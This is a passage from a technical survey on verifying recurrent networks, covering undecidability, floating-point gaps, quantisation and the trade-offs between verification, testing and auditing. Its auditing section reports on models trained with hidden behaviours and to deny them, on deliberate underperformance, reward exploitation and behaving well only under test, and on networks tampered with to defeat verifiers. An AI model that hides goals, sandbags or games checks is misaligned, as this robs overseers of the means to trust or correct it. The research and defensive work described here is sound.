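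Two numbers are enough to check a row, y for the top and z for the bottom. Both start at 0, and each new digit d changes the number to half its old value plus d/2. The updates for a whole domino are then:

A: y′ = y/8 + 3/8, z′ = z/2 + 1/2

B: y′ = y/2 + 1/2, z′ = z/8 + 5/8

After the row AB, both numbers are 11/16. Because every string starts with 1, different strings always give different numbers, so y = z exactly when the two halves match. Suppose a network treats each domino as a letter and accepts only if y = z. It accepts some non-empty word exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that could decide whether such networks accept any non-empty word could also decide whether such puzzles have solutions.

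Bollig builds the network through probabilistic automata, which can hold y and z as probabilities. The update multiplies by different numbers for different letters, but a recurrent network has only one weight matrix, so the construction gives each letter its own copy of the units. It then subtracts 1 from every copy except the current letter's. The values never exceed 1, so ReLU sets the other copies to 0.

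These theorems rule out a tool that always gives an answer, but they don't rule out a proof for a particular network. Restrictions can make a question decidable, though it may remain hard. Chen and colleagues show that finding the most probable text becomes NP-complete when its length has a polynomial limit. An exercise in Bollig's notes replaces ReLU in the hidden layer with a step function that outputs only 0 or 1. A layer of n units then has at most 2ⁿ hidden states, so the acceptance question becomes decidable.

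### Finite precision

The domino network also fails on long rows when run on a real computer. A single-precision number (32 bits) has 24 significant binary digits, so y and z lose the start of a long row, and the network can accept rows whose halves don't match.

A network that runs at finite precision has a finite number of hidden states, but usually far too many to search. Even 64 hidden units of 32 bits each allow up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ states.

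An exhaustive search only has to cover the states that the network reaches, and sometimes there are few enough to check them all. The counter n in the invented parity network would grow forever in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it stops at 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, because 2²⁴ + 1 has no single-precision form and rounds back to 2²⁴. So the network reaches exactly 50,331,648 states, and following both letters from each takes about 100 million updates, which is easy for an ordinary computer. For the repaired version of the network, which still has the counter but doesn't use it, this search would prove that the deployed program computes parity for words of every length. A trained network with 64 busy units would probably reach far too many states to search.

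### Proofs over real numbers and floating-point code

Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. Working from left to right in single precision, a computer gets 0 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ but 1 for 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. In double precision (64 bits), it gets 1 for both. Hardware, software libraries and even the number of inputs processed together can change the order in which a program adds the terms of a weighted sum. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the resulting difference between the verified network and the running one.

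Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration that rounding errors can invalidate a proof, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained image classifiers to be robust and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They looked for images whose robustness proof only barely succeeded. Near such an image, they found another within the permitted change that the running program classified differently, which MIPVerify had ruled out. They did this for several ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, each of which had its own rounding errors and needed its own images.

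Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further by altering the network itself. They took a handwritten-digit classifier that was right on 98.11 per cent of test images and made versions whose behaviour depends on how the computer rounds. One version kept that accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic but fell to 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor, got 0.11 per cent right when it processed one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed ten together.

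They gave the altered networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations:

| What triggers the wrong answers | Environments (of 8) where they appeared | Configurations that missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Many orders of addition | 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewer orders | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| Very few orders | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| A precision other than the verifier's | not part of this comparison | 10 of 10 |

The last row is the most worrying in practice, because teams often change precision between development and deployment. The third row is a failure only by a strict standard, since none of the eight environments produced the wrong answers. But it is hard to list every order of addition a complex system might use, so Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover them all.

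All of these networks were feed-forward, but tools for verifying recurrent networks use similar methods. DeepPrism, by Lin and colleagues, passes its bounds back through the layers in the same way as DeepPoly, one of the verifiers that missed the faults in the last two rows. DeepPrism also relies on Gurobi, the floating-point solver that MIPVerify used. Recurrence can also magnify rounding errors. Rounding a number just above 1 to single precision can introduce an error as large as 6 × 10⁻⁸. If each step multiplies that error by 1.2, it exceeds 0.1 after 79 steps, though it soon becomes negligible if each step halves it.

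If nobody has tampered with the network, a reasonable defence is to add a safety margin to the property, requiring the winning score to lead by more than a proven limit on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc adjustments don't restore the guarantee, so the limit has to be proven. A margin that only seems large enough doesn't protect against a supplier who chose the weights to make rounding errors large.

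Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the running program if it always computes in the same way and the verifier copies its precision, rounding and order of operations, but they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. Its rounding errors have a known limit, and the order of additions doesn't affect the result unless a sum overflows.

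Black-box methods avoid the implementation gap if they run the deployed program. A word that makes this program violate the property is a real counterexample, whatever arithmetic the program uses, and a sampling bound applies to the program as it ran. Both results still depend on details such as the batch size. If the program can give different answers to the same word, a sampling bound holds for a random word on a random run. But L\* records one answer per word, so it may build its automaton from contradictory data.

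### Code around the network

Surrounding code can also change a recurrent network's output without changing its weights. Software often processes several sequences together and pads the shorter ones with zeros to equal length. In the parity network, zero is the code for the letter b. If a service pads the one-letter word a to 60 letters, the network reads one a and 59 b's and wrongly accepts. A proof with a horizon of 59 steps would be correct, but a user could still see a fault on a one-letter word.

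The same thing happens if the service doesn't reset the hidden state between words. After a 59-letter word with an even number of a's, the counter is at 59, and the network accepts the next word if it is a single a. The proof assumed that every word starts from h₀.

Truncating long inputs can even produce a fault in a system whose network is correct. If the service passes on only the first 59 letters, the network's own fault never appears. But a word of 59 b's followed by one a reaches the network without its a, so the system wrongly accepts it.

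One remedy is to include the surrounding code in the proof, as the speech proofs do for the processing of the sound signal. The other, which is usually easier, is to send the test words through the complete service instead of directly to the network.

### Quantised and retrained versions

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Teams often do this after training, and the result is a different function. Take a network that checks whether XML tags of a single name are correctly nested, and that keeps the number of open tags in one hidden unit. In exact arithmetic it can be right at every depth. With fewer bits, the counter stops at some number and ignores any further opening tags:

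| Number format | Counter stops at | Shortest run of opening tags that it miscounts |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision, 32 bits | 16,777,216 | 16,777,217 |
| Half precision, 16 bits | 2,048 | 2,049 |
| bfloat16, 16 bits | 256 | 257 |

In half precision, 2,049 opening tags followed by 2,048 closing tags bring the counter back to zero, so the network accepts a document with an unclosed tag. A proof for the original network wouldn't cover this version, and tests on documents with ordinary nesting wouldn't show the difference. It is safest to quantise first, then verify the version that will run. Jia and Rinard also recommend verifying quantised networks, because these avoid floating-point problems.

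Retraining raises the same issue, since even a small change to the weights can matter. The faulty parity network differs from the correct one in a single output weight. The old proof still holds if the new network behaves exactly like the old one, but the result by Chen and colleagues rules out a general method for proving this in exact arithmetic. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives the same limit from the halting problem, and shows that no algorithm can even decide whether a given network could be replaced by an equivalent one with no hidden units.

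The team can still use the on-the-fly comparison of two networks by Mayr and colleagues, because it only bounds the probability that the networks disagree. Under the same distribution, the new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus that bound. To get a proof, the team has to rerun the verifier on the new weights.

### How large the verified networks are

Even a proof that models the arithmetic perfectly has to finish in a reasonable time. These are the largest networks and longest sequences in the studies from earlier sections:

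| Guarantee | Hidden units | Length | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the failure rate near a given word | no limit from the method | 500 letters | Khmelnitsky and colleagues |
| Estimated share of hidden states that lead to a forbidden action | 32 | one decision | Marzari and Marchesini |
| Robustness of an LSTM on images | 128 | 4 frames | Lin and colleagues |
| Robustness of an LSTM on images | 32 | 7 frames | Lin and colleagues |
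| Robustness of a plain network | 64 | 45 steps | Lin and Hong |
| Robustness by invariants | 8 per layer | 20 steps | Jacoby and colleagues |
| Correct decision on consistent evidence | 7 | 110 steps | Zhang and colleagues |
| Safety of a policy in a closed loop | 16 | 8 steps | Akintunde and colleagues |
| Safety of two connected networks | 8 and 4 | 4 steps | Zhang and Xu |

An entry means the method succeeded at least sometimes. At 45 steps, for example, splitting fixed only a few of the failed proofs. Jacoby and colleagues also reached 180 steps on a smaller network.

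Longer inputs seem to be a greater obstacle to verification than wider networks. When Lin and colleagues increased the hidden size from 32 to 128, DeepPrism proved more cases but took about 3.5 times as long. Adding three frames sharply reduced the number it could prove. The wider networks may have been more robust, so the comparison doesn't test the verifier alone.

No proof in the table covers an LSTM network like Google's flood model on a sequence even a tenth as long as that model's 365 days. A sampling bound would be possible today, since it needs no more runs for a larger network.

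### State space models

None of the networks in the table is a state space model, although such models have brought recurrence back into large language models. Their basic update is linear, which should make part of the verifier's work easier. Take a single hidden number with the update

h′ = 0.9h + x

If each input can change by up to r, h can change by at most r·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), which is less than 10r for a sequence of any length. A verifier can compute this bound without enclosing any curve between lines, so no relaxation error builds up from step to step.

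Real models lose much of this advantage for two reasons. They stack many layers with nonlinear functions between them, and a verifier has to approximate those functions. Widely used designs such as Mamba also let the current input determine how much of the old state to keep. The factor 0.9 then depends on x, so the update multiplies two uncertain quantities, as an LSTM gate does.

Input-dependent factors also bring back undecidability. In the domino network, each letter multiplies y and z by its own fixed factors and adds its own constants, so the update is already a two-number state space model of this type. It only needs an output layer that tests whether y = z, such as

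−ReLU(y − z) − ReLU(z − y) ≥ 0

So if the factors can be any function of the current letter and the arithmetic is exact, no algorithm can decide for every such model whether it accepts a non-empty word.

An invariant on a fixed-size hidden state can't describe the whole memory of a production model that also has attention layers. Sampling still works for these models if someone can state a property of the output and a program can check it.

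## Weigh the result against testing and auditing

A sampled check, a test and an audit could give different results for the invented parity network. The sampled check uses words of four letters on average, so the network usually passes. A tester who tries 61 a's will see the network wrongly accept them, but 60 a's would not reveal the fault, because the network should accept an even number. An auditor may investigate anything, but will find this fault only if they think to ask about word length.

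None of them has made a mistake. They chose their inputs differently, and a pass or a failure means something different in each case:

| | Verification | Testing | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every sequence in a stated set, or all but a share ε of a stated distribution | The inputs that someone ran | Whatever the auditor looked at |
| Who chooses them | Whoever writes the property and the input set or distribution | The tester, or the source of the test data | The auditor, who can change course at any time |
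| Access needed | Queries for a sampling bound, usually weights for a proof | Queries | Anything from queries to weights and training data |
| Meaning of a pass | The property holds within the stated limits | The network was right on these inputs | The auditor found nothing |
| Meaning of a failure | The property is false, once the network itself has confirmed the counterexample | The network was wrong on this input | The auditor suspects a problem, and a test may confirm it |
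| What it misses | Faults outside the property or the stated inputs | Faults on all other inputs | Faults that the auditor didn't think to look for |

The tester succeeded here because they habitually try unusually long inputs. An auditor's report of "nothing found" is the hardest to interpret, because it comes with no ε and depends on how good the auditor is.

### A perfect record on abnormal logs

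Mayr and colleagues checked a network that had done very well in testing. It classifies logs from the Hadoop Distributed File System, software that spreads large files over many computers, as normal or abnormal. Each log is a sequence of messages of 29 types, and Hadoop experts had labelled the logs. The network, an LSTM with 128 hidden units, was trained on about 4,850 normal logs, cut into windows of ten messages, to predict each next message. The classifier multiplies the probabilities that the network assigns to the messages in a log and calls the log normal if the product is above 2 × 10⁻⁷.

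The test set contained 33,600 logs, half of them abnormal, and the classifier accepted none of the abnormal ones. It misclassified 2.65 per cent of all the logs, and every error was a false alarm. (The 2020 article by Mayr and colleagues gives an accuracy of 98.35 per cent, which does not match this error rate, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.) If the test logs were a random sample, the absence of misses among 16,800 abnormal logs would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the classifier misses fewer than 1 in 5,600 abnormal logs of that kind.

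While exploring the training data, the researchers noticed that 13 of the 29 message types never occur in the normal logs. They turned this into a property: the classifier must call any log with one of these messages abnormal. On-the-fly checking ran five times at ε = δ = 0.01 and five times at 0.001. All ten runs found violations, the first after 5.6 seconds on average at the looser setting and 1.3 seconds at the stricter one. (The 2021 article once names the study's other property as the violated one, but its table shows that it was this one.)

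The classification rule probably explains how both results can be true. Each further message multiplies a log's probability by a number below 1, so short logs easily exceed the fixed threshold. If a log has two messages and the network gives the first a probability of ½, the classifier accepts any second message with a probability above 4 in 10 million, and a network rarely gives a message much less than that. In a log of ten messages, with nine at ½ each, the remaining message would need a probability above 1 in 10,000. The violations that Mayr and colleagues point out in the automaton they learned fit this explanation, since they have a forbidden message among the first two and appear to be only two messages long.

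So the test score may be a fair summary of how the classifier handles complete logs from the real system. The violations matter if short logs can reach the classifier, for example because a program crashes early or someone classifies logs while they are still being written.

The study's other property, as worded in 2020, requires that a log classified as normal contain no more than five messages of types 4 and 21 together. On-the-fly checking found no violation in samples of 600 and 8,295 logs. This is weak evidence about the network if the sampler gave all 29 message types equal probability, because any network with the same threshold would almost certainly have passed. A violating log needs at least six messages of these two types, which is very unusual in a short random log. Long random logs are almost never accepted, because the probabilities of all logs of one length add up to 1, so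 at most 5 million of them can exceed the threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁷. These limits keep the violation rate below 3 in a million whatever the network has learned, while the stricter check was meant to show only that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

### A property check where extraction timed out

The DNA study had no test set. A promoter is a stretch of DNA that helps to switch a gene on or off, and some promoters contain a TATA box, a run of six letters that marks where copying of the gene begins. Mayr and colleagues trained an LSTM network with 128 hidden units to recognise promoters with a TATA box. They used all 16,455 human promoters in their data, each 50 letters long, 2,067 with the box and 14,388 without, and trained until the network classified every one correctly.

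The property was a short Python program. It looks at the six letters from 30 to 25 positions before the start of the gene and checks that A and T together outnumber C and G. The network may accept a sequence only if it passes this check. Extraction always ran out of time, but on-the-fly checking finished at all three settings and found no violation:

| ε and δ | Random sequences in the test | Average time |
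|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 600 | 5.2 s |
| 0.001 | 8,295 | 66 s |
| 0.0001 | 105,967 | 868 s |

The check needed no labelled data beyond the training set, because the program can label any sequence. It was also more demanding than the check on the Hadoop message counts. If the letters are equally likely, the six-letter stretch fails the program's test in 42 of 64 cases. The largest sample would then have contained about 69,500 sequences that the network should reject, and it rejected them all.

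But a network that rejects everything would have done the same. Mayr and colleagues don't report how many of the other 36,400 or so sequences the network accepted. If it accepted very few, because random DNA doesn't look like a promoter, the pass is almost no evidence that the network behaves as intended. Counting them would have taken no extra runs, since the program had already run the network on every sequence. An ordinary test of the reverse inclusion, on real promoters that were not in the training data, would also help.

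### Faults outside every written property

Auditing adds most when it finds problems that the specified properties don't cover. Neither Hadoop property covers log length, but an auditor could still have found the problem with the threshold by reading the classification rule or by plotting the share of accepted logs against their length.

How often this works is hard to measure on real systems because nobody knows which faults they contain, so researchers plant faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country's interests or inventing sources on AI safety. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The models are transformers, which rely on attention instead of recurrence, so the results don't give a detection rate for recurrent networks.

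The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In the basic setting it could only chat with the target model and write that model's general instructions. In other settings it had one extra tool, and some of these tools gave access to the target's internal activations. The auditor ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Even under this lenient rule, the auditor succeeded in only 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

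Access to the internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, five tools that use this access raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on those trained hardest not to confess, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. One tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed the false leads.

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and to treat everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found it by chatting with the model. Another tool had the model write the user's messages, and it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, reflecting the model's training data. This led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the auditor identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

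At that point a team could restate the auditor's suspicion as a property that feedback on a text must not depend on where the user claims to work. This property has the same form as Bollig's fairness requirement for loans. Given a program that scores feedback, the team could sample texts, submit each one with and without the claim, and bound how often the scores differ. Verification would then show how widely the auditor's suspicion holds.

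Human auditors have succeeded too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a language model's planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training was scored. But they also cite an exercise in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Every model in their own benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

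### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither testing nor auditing will be good enough for the most capable AI systems. It calls for their developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, which can be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Such a guarantee requires a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The pendulum study has this structure on a tiny scale. Its world model is a network that imitates the simulator, its specification is a limit on the angle, and its verifier is RNSVerify.

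They give several reasons not to rely on tests. OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Queries alone cannot rule out a planted backdoor that only a rare input triggers. A good test record can also go out of date. If a driverless car covers a million miles safely, other drivers may get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Finally, a system that can recognise a test could behave well only during tests.

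Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. After engineers had developed a deeper theory, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for better theory, but it doesn't show that engineers need a formal proof for each bridge.

The main objection is that a guarantee is only as good as its specification and its world model. Specifications are difficult because, as Leucker points out, people use machine learning for tasks they can't specify. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. For instance, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on very many facts about the user and the world. A specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then someone would have to extract its beliefs reliably.

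Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete account of everything people might want. Hand-written requirements for limited properties are at level 3, and so is nearly every property that researchers have verified for a recurrent network. They note that such requirements are routine for aircraft controllers and medical devices. So the objection only slightly weakens a claim like "the alarm never sounds", but it is a serious obstacle to claiming "this system is safe".

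As for world models, a critic can say that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They give three replies:

- The proof can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most e per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ.
- An AI system is dangerous mainly if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if it can do that, accurate models of the world must be possible.
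- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The reply about errors in the model is sound, but long runs require a very small e. With e = 0.001, the guarantee for the pendulum's eight steps is 99.2 per cent. A day of control at the same rate has 1,728,000 steps, and a 99 per cent guarantee for the whole day requires an e of about 6 in a billion. Someone would have to justify that figure. If they did so by comparing the model with reality, they would need about 300 days of recorded operation without an error to reach 95 per cent confidence. The proof would then depend on a sampling bound after all, and on the assumption that the recorded days resemble the future.

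The reply about planning is weaker, because a system might predict the world well even if no one can extract a model from it that a verifier can use. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. But if the set is too broad, true properties fail verification, as happened with the trolley when the verifier allowed every possible sensor reading.

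Their last reply is right, and it applies to testers too, since they also assume their test conditions resemble use. But a field test runs in the real world and needs no model of it, so it assumes less than a proof does for the conditions it covers.

More recent work tries to improve the world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment while building a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. An agent would measure how far the two differ and correct its behaviour when that behaviour departs from the specification. The proposal cites earlier studies in which researchers learned models with a measurable error, the quantity e that the proof needs. However, it is a research vision, and an error measured on past experience could still grow in new conditions.

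Properties that concern only a network's inputs and outputs, such as parity or the Hadoop rules, avoid this half of the dispute because they need no world model.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a way to estimate how often a network fails by analysing its weights instead of sampling its outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how many runs this could save. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one disaster. Someone who knows that the disaster requires these three conditions can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in all, and multiply the results.

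Such rare failures can still matter. Hilton (2025) warns in *Low probability estimation* that they can become much more likely when the inputs change, as with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

ARC has tried its approach on very small recurrent networks. In one family, described in ARC's *AlgZoo*, the network reads a sequence of numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest. The smallest network reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, so it has to pick the smaller. With weights that ARC set by hand, its two hidden numbers start at 0 and follow the update

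p′ = ReLU(x − p + q), q′ = ReLU(p − q − x)

After the network processes x₀, p − q equals x₀, whether x₀ is positive or negative. After it processes x₁, p is ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and q is ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so p − q equals x₁ − x₀. The network picks the first position if x₁ − x₀ is positive, which is right for every pair of different numbers.

The trained version is slightly off. Where it matters, it compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁ instead of x₀ with x₁, and the factors a₀ and a₁ agree only to about 1 part in 2,048. In a plot of x₀ against x₁, this tilts the line between the two answers a little, and the network is wrong on the two thin wedges between the tilted line and the correct one. For normally distributed inputs every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the wedges have a probability of

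1/(2π · 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for similar precision. Unlike an error rate, the calculation also shows where the errors are. If a user sent only pairs that differ by less than 1 part in 2,000, the network could be wrong about half the time.

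The advantage disappeared quickly as the networks grew:

| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers read | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | over 99.99% | far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

For the largest of the three networks, ARC worked out roughly what five hidden units do. One keeps the highest number so far, excluding the latest. But most of the other units are more densely connected, and the researchers couldn't use what they had learned to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. They would regard matching the efficiency of sampling on this network as a major breakthrough. Sampling is hard to match because 10,000 random runs give the accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points and take an ordinary computer very little time.

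ARC has since had more success on wide feed-forward networks with random weights, for which its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat sampling. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), lists what remains open: very deep networks, weights that depend on each other, trained networks, and input distributions known only through examples. A trained recurrent network that processes real data presents all of these difficulties, because unrolling it gives a deep network with the same weights in every layer. According to the paper, trained networks will probably also require access to the training process, which an outside examiner may not have.

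Even a successful estimate would be a different kind of evidence from a proof, because ARC aims for a small average error and the estimate for a particular network could be wrong without warning. The approach also needs a way to recognise failures. ARC imagines a program that labels outputs as catastrophic or not, but accepts that a sufficiently clever model could fool it. This is again the specification problem, which ARC treats as a separate line of work.

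### A model evidence statement

Much of the confusion over a word like "verified" would disappear if people published the limits of their results alongside them. The statement below does this for the parity network, with one column for the sampled check and another for a proof that covers words of up to 59 letters.

| | Sampled check | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Network version | Parity network, release 1, in single precision, one word at a time | The same |
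| Property | The network accepts no word with an odd number of a's | The same |
| Inputs | Random words of a's and b's, both letters equally likely, with a stopping probability of 0.2 | All words of a's and b's up to the horizon |
| Result | No violation in 15,202 words | Proved |
| ε | 0.0005 | Not needed, as no violation exists within the horizon |
| δ | 0.0005 | Not needed |
| Horizon | No fixed limit, but the longest word drawn had 43 letters | 59 letters |
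| Assumptions | Independent draws; words in use resemble the sample; the service resets the hidden state and adds no padding | A sound verifier whose arithmetic matches the program's; the service resets the hidden state and adds no padding |
| Known violations | 61 a's in a row, found by a separate test | The same word, which is beyond the horizon |
| Not checked | Wrong rejections; whether parity is the right requirement | The same |

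The known violation doesn't invalidate either result, but the horizon row shows a customer who plans to send 60-letter words that neither result covers words that long.
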